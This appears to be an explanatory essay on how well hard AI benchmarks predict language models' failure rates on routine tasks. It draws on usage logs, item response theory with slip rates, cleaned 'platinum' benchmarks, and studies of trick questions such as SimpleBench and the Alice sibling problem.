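By its own estimate, Claude failed a third of the requests, so they weren't easy for it either. Among API records, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more. The level of education a request required mattered much less, with success rates on Claude.ai of 70% for requests that needed less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level ones. Sorting requests into easy and hard by academic level, as many benchmarks do, would therefore predict little about where Claude failed.

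These figures are rough. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ratings on small samples and vouch only for their general direction. An API record holds one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so Claude may have marked unfinished work as a failure. That could partly explain why API tasks succeeded less often than chat tasks even though they were shorter. Today's models are also much better than those of November 2025, so the 67% doesn't describe current performance. Still, it is evidence against the idea that everyday requests are so simple that models rarely fail at them.

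### Users choose what they send

The logs include only the tasks that people tried. Appel and colleagues point out that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate in the logs will be higher than the model's true rate on everything users would like done. If an accountant gives a model one difficult reconciliation, gets nonsense back and does the next fifty by hand, the log will contain only one hard request. Demand for hard tasks is therefore probably higher than any usage study can show.

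People also skip asking models for help with very small tasks, because explaining the task can take longer than doing it. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks people bring to Claude require more education, on average, than tasks in the wider economy. Among travel agents' tasks, for example, users ask Claude for help planning complicated trips but rarely for help buying tickets or collecting payments. So logged requests may be easier than the tasks users would like to delegate but harder than much of their daily work.

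Users also adjust as they learn what works. PPC Land reports from the March 2026 edition of the index that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on similar tasks with the same model. Appel and colleagues warn that a more capable model might not show a higher success rate in the logs, because people may give it harder work. A fixed suite avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use one for measuring progress even if its tasks are unusual.

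### Counting requests, hours or harm

Usage studies usually count each message or conversation once, so a recipe counts for as much as a day's programming. That is a choice, and a different choice can change which model looks better. If n_d is the number of requests in difficulty band d, and v_d is how much each one matters in hours, money or some other unit, then the band's weight is

w_d = n_d · v_d / Σ n_j · v_j

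where the sum runs over all the bands. Take models A and B from the first section. A is more dependable on easy tasks, and B is better at medium and hard ones. Suppose that a person needs six minutes for an easy task, one hour for a medium one and ten hours for a hard one.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by requests | 80% | 17% | 3% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
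| Weighted by hours | 14.5% | 30.9% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 56.6% |

Three requests in a hundred now account for more than half of the weight, and B scores higher. A customer who cares most about saving skilled people's time could be right to choose B based on a hard suite, even though nearly all of the customer's requests are routine.

Failures on easy tasks can instead do more harm. Suppose someone checks every medium and hard result, so a failure there costs £10 of the checker's time. Nobody checks the easy results, so a failure sends out a wrong payment and costs £100. In a thousand requests, A fails about 8 easy tasks and 58 others, which costs £1,380. B fails about 32 easy tasks and 46 or 47 others, which costs nearly £3,700.

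The prices are invented, but people can't check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If employees read only some of it, they will presumably skip the parts that look easy.

Data on the value of requests are harder to find than data on the requests themselves. Anthropic's June edition uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to measure how much computing each work conversation takes. A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app uses more than three times as many. If conversations are weighted by computing, one app therefore counts for at least fifteen explanations. Conversations about better-paid work also tend to use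 more tokens, but pay is only a rough guide to token use. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question about whether two drugs are safe together might take few tokens to answer, but a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient.

### Workloads change

The week that researchers sample can also affect which tasks they see. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in November would contain few of them, although a mistake on a tax return can be expensive.

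Over the longer term, people have been giving models bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied how people use Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people other than software developers, the tool's first audience. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold, though that share may have started very small. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that at Anthropic, an extreme case, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour that employees worked by August 2026.

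Simple requests are growing too. Claude's most recent users bring it tasks from lower-paid work than early adopters did, and OpenAI (2026) reports that people increasingly used ChatGPT for recurring tasks in the first quarter of the year. People seem to be bringing models both simpler and harder tasks, which makes a single "ordinary" difficulty distribution less useful than it would have been in 2024.

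What counts as routine also changes for individual users. If a programmer gives an agent a day-long job every morning, such jobs are routine for that programmer, provided that a competent programmer could do them without special difficulty. Terminal-Bench may already be closer to that programmer's ordinary work than a set of short questions would be. A billing department that handles the same kind of invoices as before still needs a test that includes them.

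## What can a hard test measure about performance on easy tasks?

A billing department might want to use a model's score on hard tasks to calculate how often the model will fail on invoices. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who take exams, provides a formula for this kind of calculation. Working through the formula also shows what the department must assume about the model before trusting the answer.

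### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

The theory places models and tasks on a single scale. Each model has an ability, θ (the Greek letter theta), and each task or question, which the theory calls an item, has a difficulty, b. In a widely used version, the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and approaches zero as ability falls below it.

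The other parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with the model's ability. With a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. With a = 2, the same models succeed 88% and 12% of the time, so the item separates them more sharply.

Researchers cannot observe θ, a and b directly, so they use a computer to find the values that best explain a table of which models got which items right, meaning the values that make those results most probable. An item that nearly every model fails gets a high b, whether or not people find it hard. The scale also has no natural zero. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, for example, Land and Bikel (2026) set the average ability of the models they tested to about 0 and the standard deviation to about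 1. An ability of 2 in one study is therefore not comparable with an ability of 2 in another.

### Why items at even odds are the most useful

An item provides little evidence about ability if the model was almost certain to pass it, or almost certain to fail. The theory measures this with test information, which is the sum over all the items in a test of

a² · P(1 − P)

A small increase in ability raises the chance of success by aP(1 − P) per unit, which is the signal. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P), is the noise. Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives the task's information, a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

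With a = 1, a single item provides the following information.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match one item at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 101 |

An item that is too hard for a model gives the same amount of information about its ability as an item that is too easy by the same distance. A hundred items that the model has even odds of answering correctly give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2. If all the items are six units too easy, or all six units too hard, the standard error is about 2, which is large enough that an average model could be mistaken for one of the best.

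The most useful items therefore change as models improve. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, simulated a model in training and calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Very easy items provided the most information at the start, and very difficult ones did at the end. (Adaptive tests use this principle to choose items that suit each model.)

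Floor and ceiling effects follow from the same formula. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and each takes three tests of 100 items with a = 1.

| Difficulty of the items | Expected score at θ = 0 | Expected score at θ = 1 | Chance that the abler model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 53% |
| b = 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | over 99.9% |
| b = −4.5 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 53% |

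The difference in ability is the same in every row. Both models are on the flat bottom of the curve on the very hard test and on the flat top on the very easy one, so one unit of ability changes the expected score by only 0.7 points. When the stronger model doesn't score higher on either test, the models usually tie.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively when writing short logical proofs. Proofs may require somewhat different skills, so the ceiling on MATH 500 scores probably isn't the only reason the proof scores are more spread out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue that a benchmark is still useful when the top two or three models score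 95%, because it can separate weaker models until most models score above 90%.

### Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, applied the two-parameter model to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They started with the 513 that don't involve an image, and with the 29 AI models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of them. Mean accuracy was 17%. All 29 models failed 85 of the questions, which therefore couldn't help to separate them, and Sharma and colleagues fitted the formula to the other 428. Some of the 85 may be very hard, and others may have a wrong answer in the key. Land and Bikel regard unanimous disagreement with a reference answer as a sign of such an error.

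Sharma and colleagues found that a single ability accounted for most of the pattern of right and wrong answers. If subjects such as mathematics and biology each required a separate ability, questions from the same subject should have formed clusters. But subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns, close to the 3.1% they explained on average by chance in simulations with just one ability. Further simulations suggested that the method would usually have detected separate abilities unless they were very closely correlated. However, the models' rankings varied between subjects more than a single ability would predict, so smaller differences may exist. The data contain only exam questions, so they provide no evidence about routine tasks such as handling invoices.

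The exam measured the strongest models least well. Information peaked at θ = −0.35, near most of the models, and fell sharply above θ = 0, where only the best two or three were. This is surprising because the exam's builders filtered it to be hard for leading models. It happened partly because the most difficult questions tended to have low discrimination. Engineering questions had a median difficulty of 1.65 and a median discrimination of 0.77, while computer science questions had medians of about 0.10 and 2.63. The peak information from a question with the computer science values is about twelve times the peak from one with the engineering values. But for a model with θ = 2, the engineering question is about three times as informative, because the model almost always gets the computer science question right.

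These estimates are uncertain. With only 29 models, a question that perfectly splits the strong models from the weak ones gets an unlimited discrimination estimate. Sharma and colleagues capped the values at 5, and between 14% and 26% of questions exceeded the cap, depending on the random starting point of the calculation. The location of the information peak also moved with the starting point, but the top models and the comparisons between subjects were stable. The 513 questions are only about a fifth of the exam. The two-parameter model also ignores guessing, a strange omission for multiple-choice questions. So the loss of precision among the strongest models is plausible, but the study can't establish exactly where it begins.

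*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 benchmarks using results from 12 models. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the lowest average discrimination, and TheoremQA, another science benchmark, had the second lowest. But these two also provided the most information about the models and left the most room for improvement. MATH had the highest discrimination but ranked tenth for information.

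When Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 most discriminating items across all the benchmarks, the items separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models' scores hardly differed. Discrimination describes how steeply the probability of success rises around an item's own difficulty, and the strong models may be far above that point. For a model three units above an item's difficulty, an item with discrimination a = 2 provides information of 0.010, while an item with a = 1 provides 0.045. The steeper item is less informative because the model's success rate on it is already closer to 100%.

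Low average discrimination is therefore a poor reason to reject a hard benchmark. The finding also comes from a small set of older models, and estimates of discrimination may not carry over well to new settings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that selecting benchmark items by difficulty alone preserved the models' rankings better than selecting them by both difficulty and discrimination.

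### From a hard score to an easy task

Suppose a model gets half the items right on a suite where every item has b = 2 and a = 1. Its ability, θ, must be about 2. We can then use the formula to estimate its chance of success on an easy item without testing it on one. If the easy item has b = −4, the chance is 99.75%, or about one failure in 400.

The calculation assumes that one ability determines performance on both hard and easy tasks, and that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier.

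The two-parameter model assumes a single ability, so a language model with more of it has a better chance on every item. There is some evidence against this assumption even within one hard suite. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two 70-billion-parameter models both scored about 65%, only seven items apart, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other was better at simple logic puzzles.

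Some differences had little to do with skill. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. The versions got 109 and 113 right, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. These are selected examples from older models, so they don't show how much today's leading models differ in this way. Still, if two models with similar totals can fail on such different items in one suite, there is even less reason to assume that a mathematics score predicts how well a model copies figures from a supplier's letter.

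### Slip rates

Even if one ability governs every task, success might level off below 100%. The four-parameter model allows for this:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of success by guessing, and d is the upper limit on the chance of success, however able the model is. If guessing doesn't help, c is zero and the two-parameter formula is multiplied by d. The slip rate, the chance that a model fails a task well within its ability, is 1 − d. Scientists who study perception use the same idea for people whose attention lapses. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that such lapses compress the whole success curve vertically.

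In the following example, Model X has an ability of 2 and a slip rate of 3%, and Model Y has an ability of 1.5 and a slip rate of 0.5%. All items have a = 1, and guessing doesn't help.

| Difficulty of the items | Success of X | Success of Y | X if it never slipped | Y if it never slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 48.5% | 37.6% | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| b = 0 | 85.4% | 81.3% | 88.1% | 81.8% |
| b = −2 | 95.3% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
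| b = −4 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.75% | 99.6% |

On the hard items, with b = 2, X leads by 11 points. On easy items with b = −4, X fails more than three times as often as Y, about 3.2% of the time compared with 0.9%. Y overtakes X below a difficulty of about −1.2, where both succeed about 93% of the time. The two-parameter model can't describe X and Y, because it predicts that the abler one will be ahead at every difficulty.

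Hard items provide little information about the slip rate. X's slips lower its score by only 1.5 points at b = 2, and a model with an ability of 1.94 and no slips would also score 48.5%. We could not distinguish the two models with any number of items at that difficulty. At b = −4, however, the model without slips would fail about 0.26% of the time, and X fails twelve times as often.

Even if someone knew X's exact ability and only needed to estimate its slip rate, the standard error after 1,000 items with b = 2 would be about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the slip rate itself. With 1,000 items at b = −4, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

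Most failures on easy items are slips. X fails about 32 in 1,000 items at difficulty b = −4, and 30 of those failures are slips. Just over half of Y's failures at that difficulty are slips, and the share would rise on easier items.

Slips also make easy items worse at measuring ability. At b = −4, a 3% slip rate reduces an item's information about X's ability from 0.0025 to about 0.0002. Someone building a benchmark to rank models by ability therefore has good reason to leave out the easy items that would reveal slips.

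A slip rate that stays the same would also limit how much users gain from better models. If a successor to X had an ability of 4 and the same 3% slip rate, the success rate on the hard items would rise from 48.5% to 85.4%, but the failure rate at b = −4 would fall only from 3.2% to 3.0%.

### What exam designers and perception researchers do about slips

The upper limit showed little benefit at first. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, found that it improved the fit to only two of four sets of exam results and left the students' ability estimates mostly unchanged. Research on the four-parameter model then stagnated for a quarter-century, perhaps because of such discouraging results, according to Jian, Dai and Deng (2021) in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*.

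Exam designers want to estimate ability, so they can reasonably ignore a 1.5-point change in the score on a hard test. But that change can accompany a twelvefold difference in failures on easy tasks, which matters to someone who sends a model thousands of them.

Jian and colleagues illustrate how the two purposes differ with a hypothetical ten-question test, with difficulties from −4 to 4. One student answers only the four easiest questions correctly. Another misses the easiest question, answers the next four correctly, and misses the rest. The two-parameter model gives both students the same ability estimate, −0.755. When Jian and colleagues apply a method that allows for careless errors, the first student's estimate hardly changes, at −0.709, but the second student's rises to 0.056, almost the same as that of a student who answered all five correctly. Discounting the mistake on the easiest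 question is sensible when the aim is to find out what a student can do, but a company that pays invoices has to count mistakes on easy tasks.

Perception researchers try to count lapses. A typical hearing test plays pairs of tones that get closer together until the listener can barely tell them apart. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, point out that such tests don't usually contain information about the upper limit of success, because most trials are near the edge of what the listener can hear. Researchers can add "catch trials", which are so easy that a failure is probably a lapse. In a study of 350 schoolchildren, the children failed 19% of the catch trials on average, while trained adults rarely have lapse rates as high as 5%. Witton and colleagues also found in simulations that a group that lapses more often can appear to have worse hearing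 than a group that hears equally well.

Most failures on a hard suite happen because the tasks are too difficult for the model, and a few happen because the model slips on work it can do. The score combines both kinds of failure, and the suite contains few easy items that could separate them.

### Can researchers find slip rates in existing benchmark data?

Researchers could fit the four-parameter model to published results, but the upper limit is hard to estimate without many easy items. Winsteps' *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, a help page for software that fits such models, notes that the estimates may be poor where data are sparse, and that many analysts therefore assume a value.

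Published fits often give each item an upper limit, whereas X and Y each have their own limit. Land and Bikel fitted limits to 19,164 items using results from 114 models. The limit was above 99.9% for nearly two-thirds of the items, and the items with low limits were mostly those with wrong reference answers. Zhou and colleagues found the lowest average limits in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and attributed these to vague or flawed questions. A low limit in a hard suite may therefore be due to faulty items rather than slips.

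High limits on items don't show that models never slip. If a few models each slip at random on 3% of items, their failures will be scattered, and most items will still seem to have a limit near 100%. To measure slip rates, researchers would have to give each model its own limit. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* describes a version of this for human test-takers, with a limit that varies from person to person.

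The usual data preparation also removes some of the best evidence. Before fitting their model, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which all the models except specialised scoring models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. An estimate of slip rates that leaves out the items every model passed will be too high.

### When a hard score is a good guide

A score on a hard test can predict success on easier tasks if they require the same ability and slips cause few of the failures. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimated models' abilities on one benchmark and used the estimates to forecast performance on others. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, they report accurate forecasts where the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. A benchmark of difficult programming tasks may well predict performance on moderately difficult ones.

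Slips also matter less for weak models. A model with an ability of −2 would fail 12% of items at b = −4 even if it never slipped, so X would still be a much better choice for easy work. With a slip rate of 3% and a = 1, slips cause about as many failures as lack of ability when the model's ability is 3.5 units above the item's difficulty. When the gap is larger, slips cause most of the failures. As models improve, this will be true of a growing share of routine tasks, unless slip rates also fall.

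If two models have the same slip rate, and the same single ability governs both hard and easy tasks, the more capable model will do at least as well as the other on easy tasks. The hard test's ranking then holds for easy tasks, but anyone who ignores slips will underestimate how often both models fail on them.

How much a hard test helps in choosing between strong models depends on how slip rates vary with ability. If more capable models slip less, the score could predict failures on easy tasks quite well, even though the hard items provide almost no direct evidence of slips. If slip rates are unrelated to ability, or if training on hard problems raises them, the model with the higher score could be the worse choice for invoices. The theory can't show which is true, because its formula doesn't relate θ to d.

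The evidence has to come from testing many models on easy tasks with carefully checked answers. Even then, a failure on an easy task isn't always a slip. People can fail the easiest items in an experiment because those items weren't easy enough, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as slips only the errors that remain however easy the task becomes. About half of Y's failures at b = −4 would disappear on easier items, while nearly all of X's would remain.

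## Do models that solve hard tasks still fail easy ones?

By 2024 some language models could add two fifty-digit numbers but might still get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, use this example to explain why failures on easy tasks matter. Someone who has seen a model add the fifty-digit numbers correctly will probably trust it with the easier sum.

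The team (not the Zhou and colleagues who compared 11 benchmarks with item response theory) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, a family of open models from the BigScience research project. The models did five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming information. The last kind is the closest to routine work. In one task, the model has to extract the part of an email address after the @ sign, and in another it has to list the drugs in a patient's medical history in alphabetical order.

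Zhou and colleagues graded most of the tasks by features that make them harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a human study to put all five kinds of task on one scale from 0 to 100, which estimates how often an average person would fail.

The models' success rate fell as tasks got harder, as item response theory would predict, but it usually didn't reach 100% even on the easiest tasks. The one exception was GPT-4 on the easiest science questions, which it answered almost perfectly. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest tasks right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. A suite of hard tasks would have shown this progress, but someone who used the models mostly for easy tasks would have noticed little of it.

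Newer models were also less likely than early ones to decline to answer, and more likely to give plausible wrong answers. This makes errors harder for users to catch on both easy and hard tasks.

However, the human difficulty scale is a poor guide to which tasks are routine. It implies that an average person would fail the email address task 39% of the time, but a competent office worker would hardly ever get it wrong. The models are also several years old, and few companies would choose them today.

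### Saturated benchmarks without the faulty questions

The "platinum" benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues made from fifteen older ones are a better test of easy tasks, because people checked the answers. The researchers took random samples from many of the benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One word problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

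Cleaning left 3,000 of the original 3,662 questions, and 2,752 of those involve only text. The effect on errors varied a lot. The average model's errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. But on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, they only fell from 16.6 to 15.0, so almost all of the failures there were genuine.

The table shows total errors across all the text questions for four of the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested in January 2025.

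| Model | Errors on 2,752 text questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (high reasoning effort) | 13 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 39 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 65 | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small | 275 | 10.0% |

By early 2025, models were close to perfect on a small range of very simple questions. Three of the benchmarks contain arithmetic problems that take only a step or two, and the 24 models together gave 17 wrong answers in about 10,000 attempts at these, or about one in 600.

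Some of the remaining errors are strange. One Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. Three models had trouble with questions about which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, correctly stated that the Russians had blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but then gave the blockade as the second event. On newly generated questions of this form, each of the three models failed over 85%, while other models had no trouble.

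Vendrow and colleagues conclude that more capable models are also more reliable, and the larger model in a family usually made fewer errors than the smaller one. However, o3-mini, a reasoning model, made only six errors across the six mathematics sets but 35 on a single set of reading questions, where GPT-4o made nine.

### Questions that are easy for people but hard for models

Other researchers have written new questions that most people should find easy. The best known collection is SimpleBench. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Each question has six possible answers, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

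SimpleBench reports that people without specialist knowledge scored 83.7%, while o1-preview scored 41.7% when the benchmark was new. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro at the top with 76.4%. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded a new leader, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% as of 8 September 2026, both above the human score.

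That figure is rough, however, because it comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, even ignoring differences between the people. Small differences between a model's score and this figure therefore mean little.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports at 98% on research-level mathematics, scored 83.6% on SimpleBench, missing about one question in six. The nine people who took the test also missed about one in six, so the questions are harder than routine tasks such as moving a meeting, and the model's score does not show that it fails easy tasks.

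The questions in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) look easier. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another is whether to search online for help or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. The benchmark has 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a mistake that models tend to make. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

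Tang didn't test any people, so the claim that an average adult would answer correctly within seconds is untested. All eight models failed three of the questions every time. These failures could reflect real blind spots, or the questions could have debatable answers. One question involves a boat that needs repairs at a dock 100 metres away. The expected answer is to sail there, but a sensible person might first walk over to ask whether the dock has room.

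The detailed results are also less precise than they look. Tang describes running each question ten times, but the published totals of 300 answers per model match only three runs. Extended reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on one category of physics questions by 27 percentage points, which Tang takes as a sign of overthinking. That category has five questions, so with three runs of each, the drop is four answers out of 15.

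### Altered puzzles and changed numbers

Researchers can more easily see why a model fails if they change only one thing about a question. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make each one trivial.

One puzzle is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and proving that they can't takes some mathematics. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all become maroon.

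All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. Even o3, the strongest model on the easy versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Many wrong solutions followed the solution to the famous puzzle almost exactly, as 22 of o1's 97 attempts did.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also rewrote the easy version with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. In one, chameleons became football fans who switch teams. If the models had failed the easy versions because they couldn't do the reasoning, they should have failed the rewritten versions too.

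| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better when the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, which is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the errors. It didn't cause all of them, because even o3 got a fifth of the reworded questions wrong, and some of those questions may be less obvious than their writers believed. On these 64 puzzles, o3 also did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals, so the effect may already have been fading in the best models of mid-2025.

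In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 four versions of a simple question, 60 times each, changing only the small numbers in it. The question says how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, and asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and wrong nearly every time on another.

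The researchers then checked whether the models understood the parts of the problem. They kept the description of the family but asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original. Models that had failed the original did well on both, so they could read the numbers, add, and count Alice as a girl.

Some models that scored well on harder tests still often failed easy questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 58.8% on a variant of the Alice question about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the variant. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on a set of these variants, and their scores changed much less when the numbers in the question changed. The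 newest models in the study date from 2025, so it doesn't show whether today's leading models still have the weakness.

### Why these scores aren't ordinary error rates

A trick question here is one that people find easy but that someone wrote or selected because models get it wrong. Hard suites are produced by the same kind of selection. Epoch AI notes that SimpleBench's questions were meant to challenge the models of the time. Tang drew the BrainBench categories from earlier studies of model failures, online collections of AI mistakes, and exploratory testing. Malek and colleagues started from puzzles that models were likely to have memorised.

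Suppose a million ordinary requests include 500, or one in 2,000, that a model always gets wrong. If a benchmark writer builds a test from 100 of those 500, the model will score 0%. It would also score 0% on a test built this way if it always got 50,000 of the million wrong. The score therefore gives almost no information about how often users will meet the problem.

To work that out, we would need to know how common such questions are in the workload. If t is the share of requests that resemble trick questions, f is the failure rate on those, and g is the failure rate on all other requests, then

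overall failure rate = t · f + (1 − t) · g

A model might fail 20% of trick questions and 0.5% of all other requests. If one request in 1,000 resembles a trick question, the overall failure rate is 0.52%, and trick questions hardly affect it. If one in 20 does, the rate is about 1.5%, and trick questions cause two-thirds of the failures. None of these studies measured how often real requests resemble trick questions. People sometimes ask whether to walk or drive somewhere, but rarely when they need the car at the destination. Questions from people whose internet connection is down are probably also rare, since they would usually need a phone to reach an online model.

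Routine tasks differ from trick questions because what makes a task routine is that it is common. If the collection of basic questions that Perez-Cruz and Wang propose contained only questions that models fail, it would have the same limitation as other trick questions.

A high score on trick questions can mislead too. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice question in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and was right almost every time on the original question and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but it did badly on an unpublished version with both characters. The researchers suspected that the published questions were in its training data. To see whether this could explain the pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the Alice question. Its scores on the first two versions rose from near zero to high, but it still failed the third. We can't rule out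 a similar cause for the rapid rise in SimpleBench scores, although broader improvements in reasoning probably account for much of it.

Trick questions are still useful for finding out how models fail. A developer who learns that a model rounds numbers up when it shouldn't can fix the problem, however many users it affects.

### Overlearned patterns, unusual input and slips

The failures in these studies have at least three causes, and a user can do something different about each.

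Some failures, including the one on the chameleon puzzle, come from patterns that a model has learned too well. Vendrow and colleagues asked the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, noted that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus, and rounded up to 738. Rounding up is right in most problems of this type because the division leaves a remainder, but 4,422 divides evenly by six. The model made this mistake in 20% of similar problems in which the answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had more divisors. Nobody has explained why. An overlearned pattern tends to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, so asking the model several times and taking the most common answer may not help, but changing the wording might.

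Other failures come from input unlike what the model usually sees, even if the underlying problem is familiar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. One of these uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and another requires programs to be written as Shakespearean plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4, even though the models had the language's documentation and, in the best run, up to five attempts with error messages in between.

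This is an extreme case, and not really a failure on easy tasks, since the inventors of these languages meant them to be difficult for people too. But it shows that a success rate in one format can be a poor predictor of success in another. Milder changes also hurt performance. In tests by Malek and colleagues, most models were much worse at counting a letter in a paragraph than at counting a word, probably because models read text in chunks that often contain several letters.

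Irrelevant material may be a more common problem in real requests, which often come with long email threads attached. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, to each of 60 economics problems. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The problems were graduate-level, and models already failed about four in ten without the extra passage, so the effect on easy tasks could be much smaller.

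The last kind of failure is the slip, which the upper limit in the four-parameter model describes. A slip has no particular trigger, and the model usually gets the same request right. Slips are the hardest failures to study because any single one could have another cause, and researchers need repeated runs to tell. GPT-4's failures on the Alice question clearly weren't slips, since slips would have affected all four versions about equally, not just some of them.

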